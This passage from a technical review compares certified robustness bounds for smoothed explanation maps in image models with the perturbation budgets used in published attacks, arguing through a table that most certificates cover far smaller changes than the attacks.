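Attack results are consistent with the published limits. Wang and Kong attacked each digit 20 times, for a total of 200,000 attacks per setting, and found no similarity below the theoretical limit. But failed attacks cannot prove that a limit holds, which is why researchers want a certificate. The tests are better evidence that smoothed maps are hard to change much with the available attack.

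### Certified budgets beside attack budgets

A limit of $R$ on Euclidean length covers every perturbation that changes each of an image's $d$ values by at most $R/\sqrt d$. The results can therefore be stated on the 0 to 255 scale that the attacks use.

| Result | Images | Per-pixel budget covered | Budget in a published top-k attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gu and colleagues, top 15 unchanged | Traffic signs, one example | 0.23 | 8 |
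| Wang and Kong (2024), as published | Digits | 4.6 to 9.1 | 76.5 |
| | ImageNet | 0.3 to 1.3 | 8 |
| The same, with the correct formula and a radius of 3.5 | Digits | at most 1.5 | 76.5 |
| | ImageNet | at most 0.008 | 8 |
| Wang and Kong (2023), linear approximation | CIFAR-10 | 25.5 | 8 |

Only the 2023 bound covers changes as large as the attack budgets, and it does so by assuming that the map is linear. The certificate for traffic signs covers changes of up to 0.23 brightness levels, about a thirty-fifth of the usual attack budget. Ordinary image files store brightness in whole levels, so any altered file falls outside that range.
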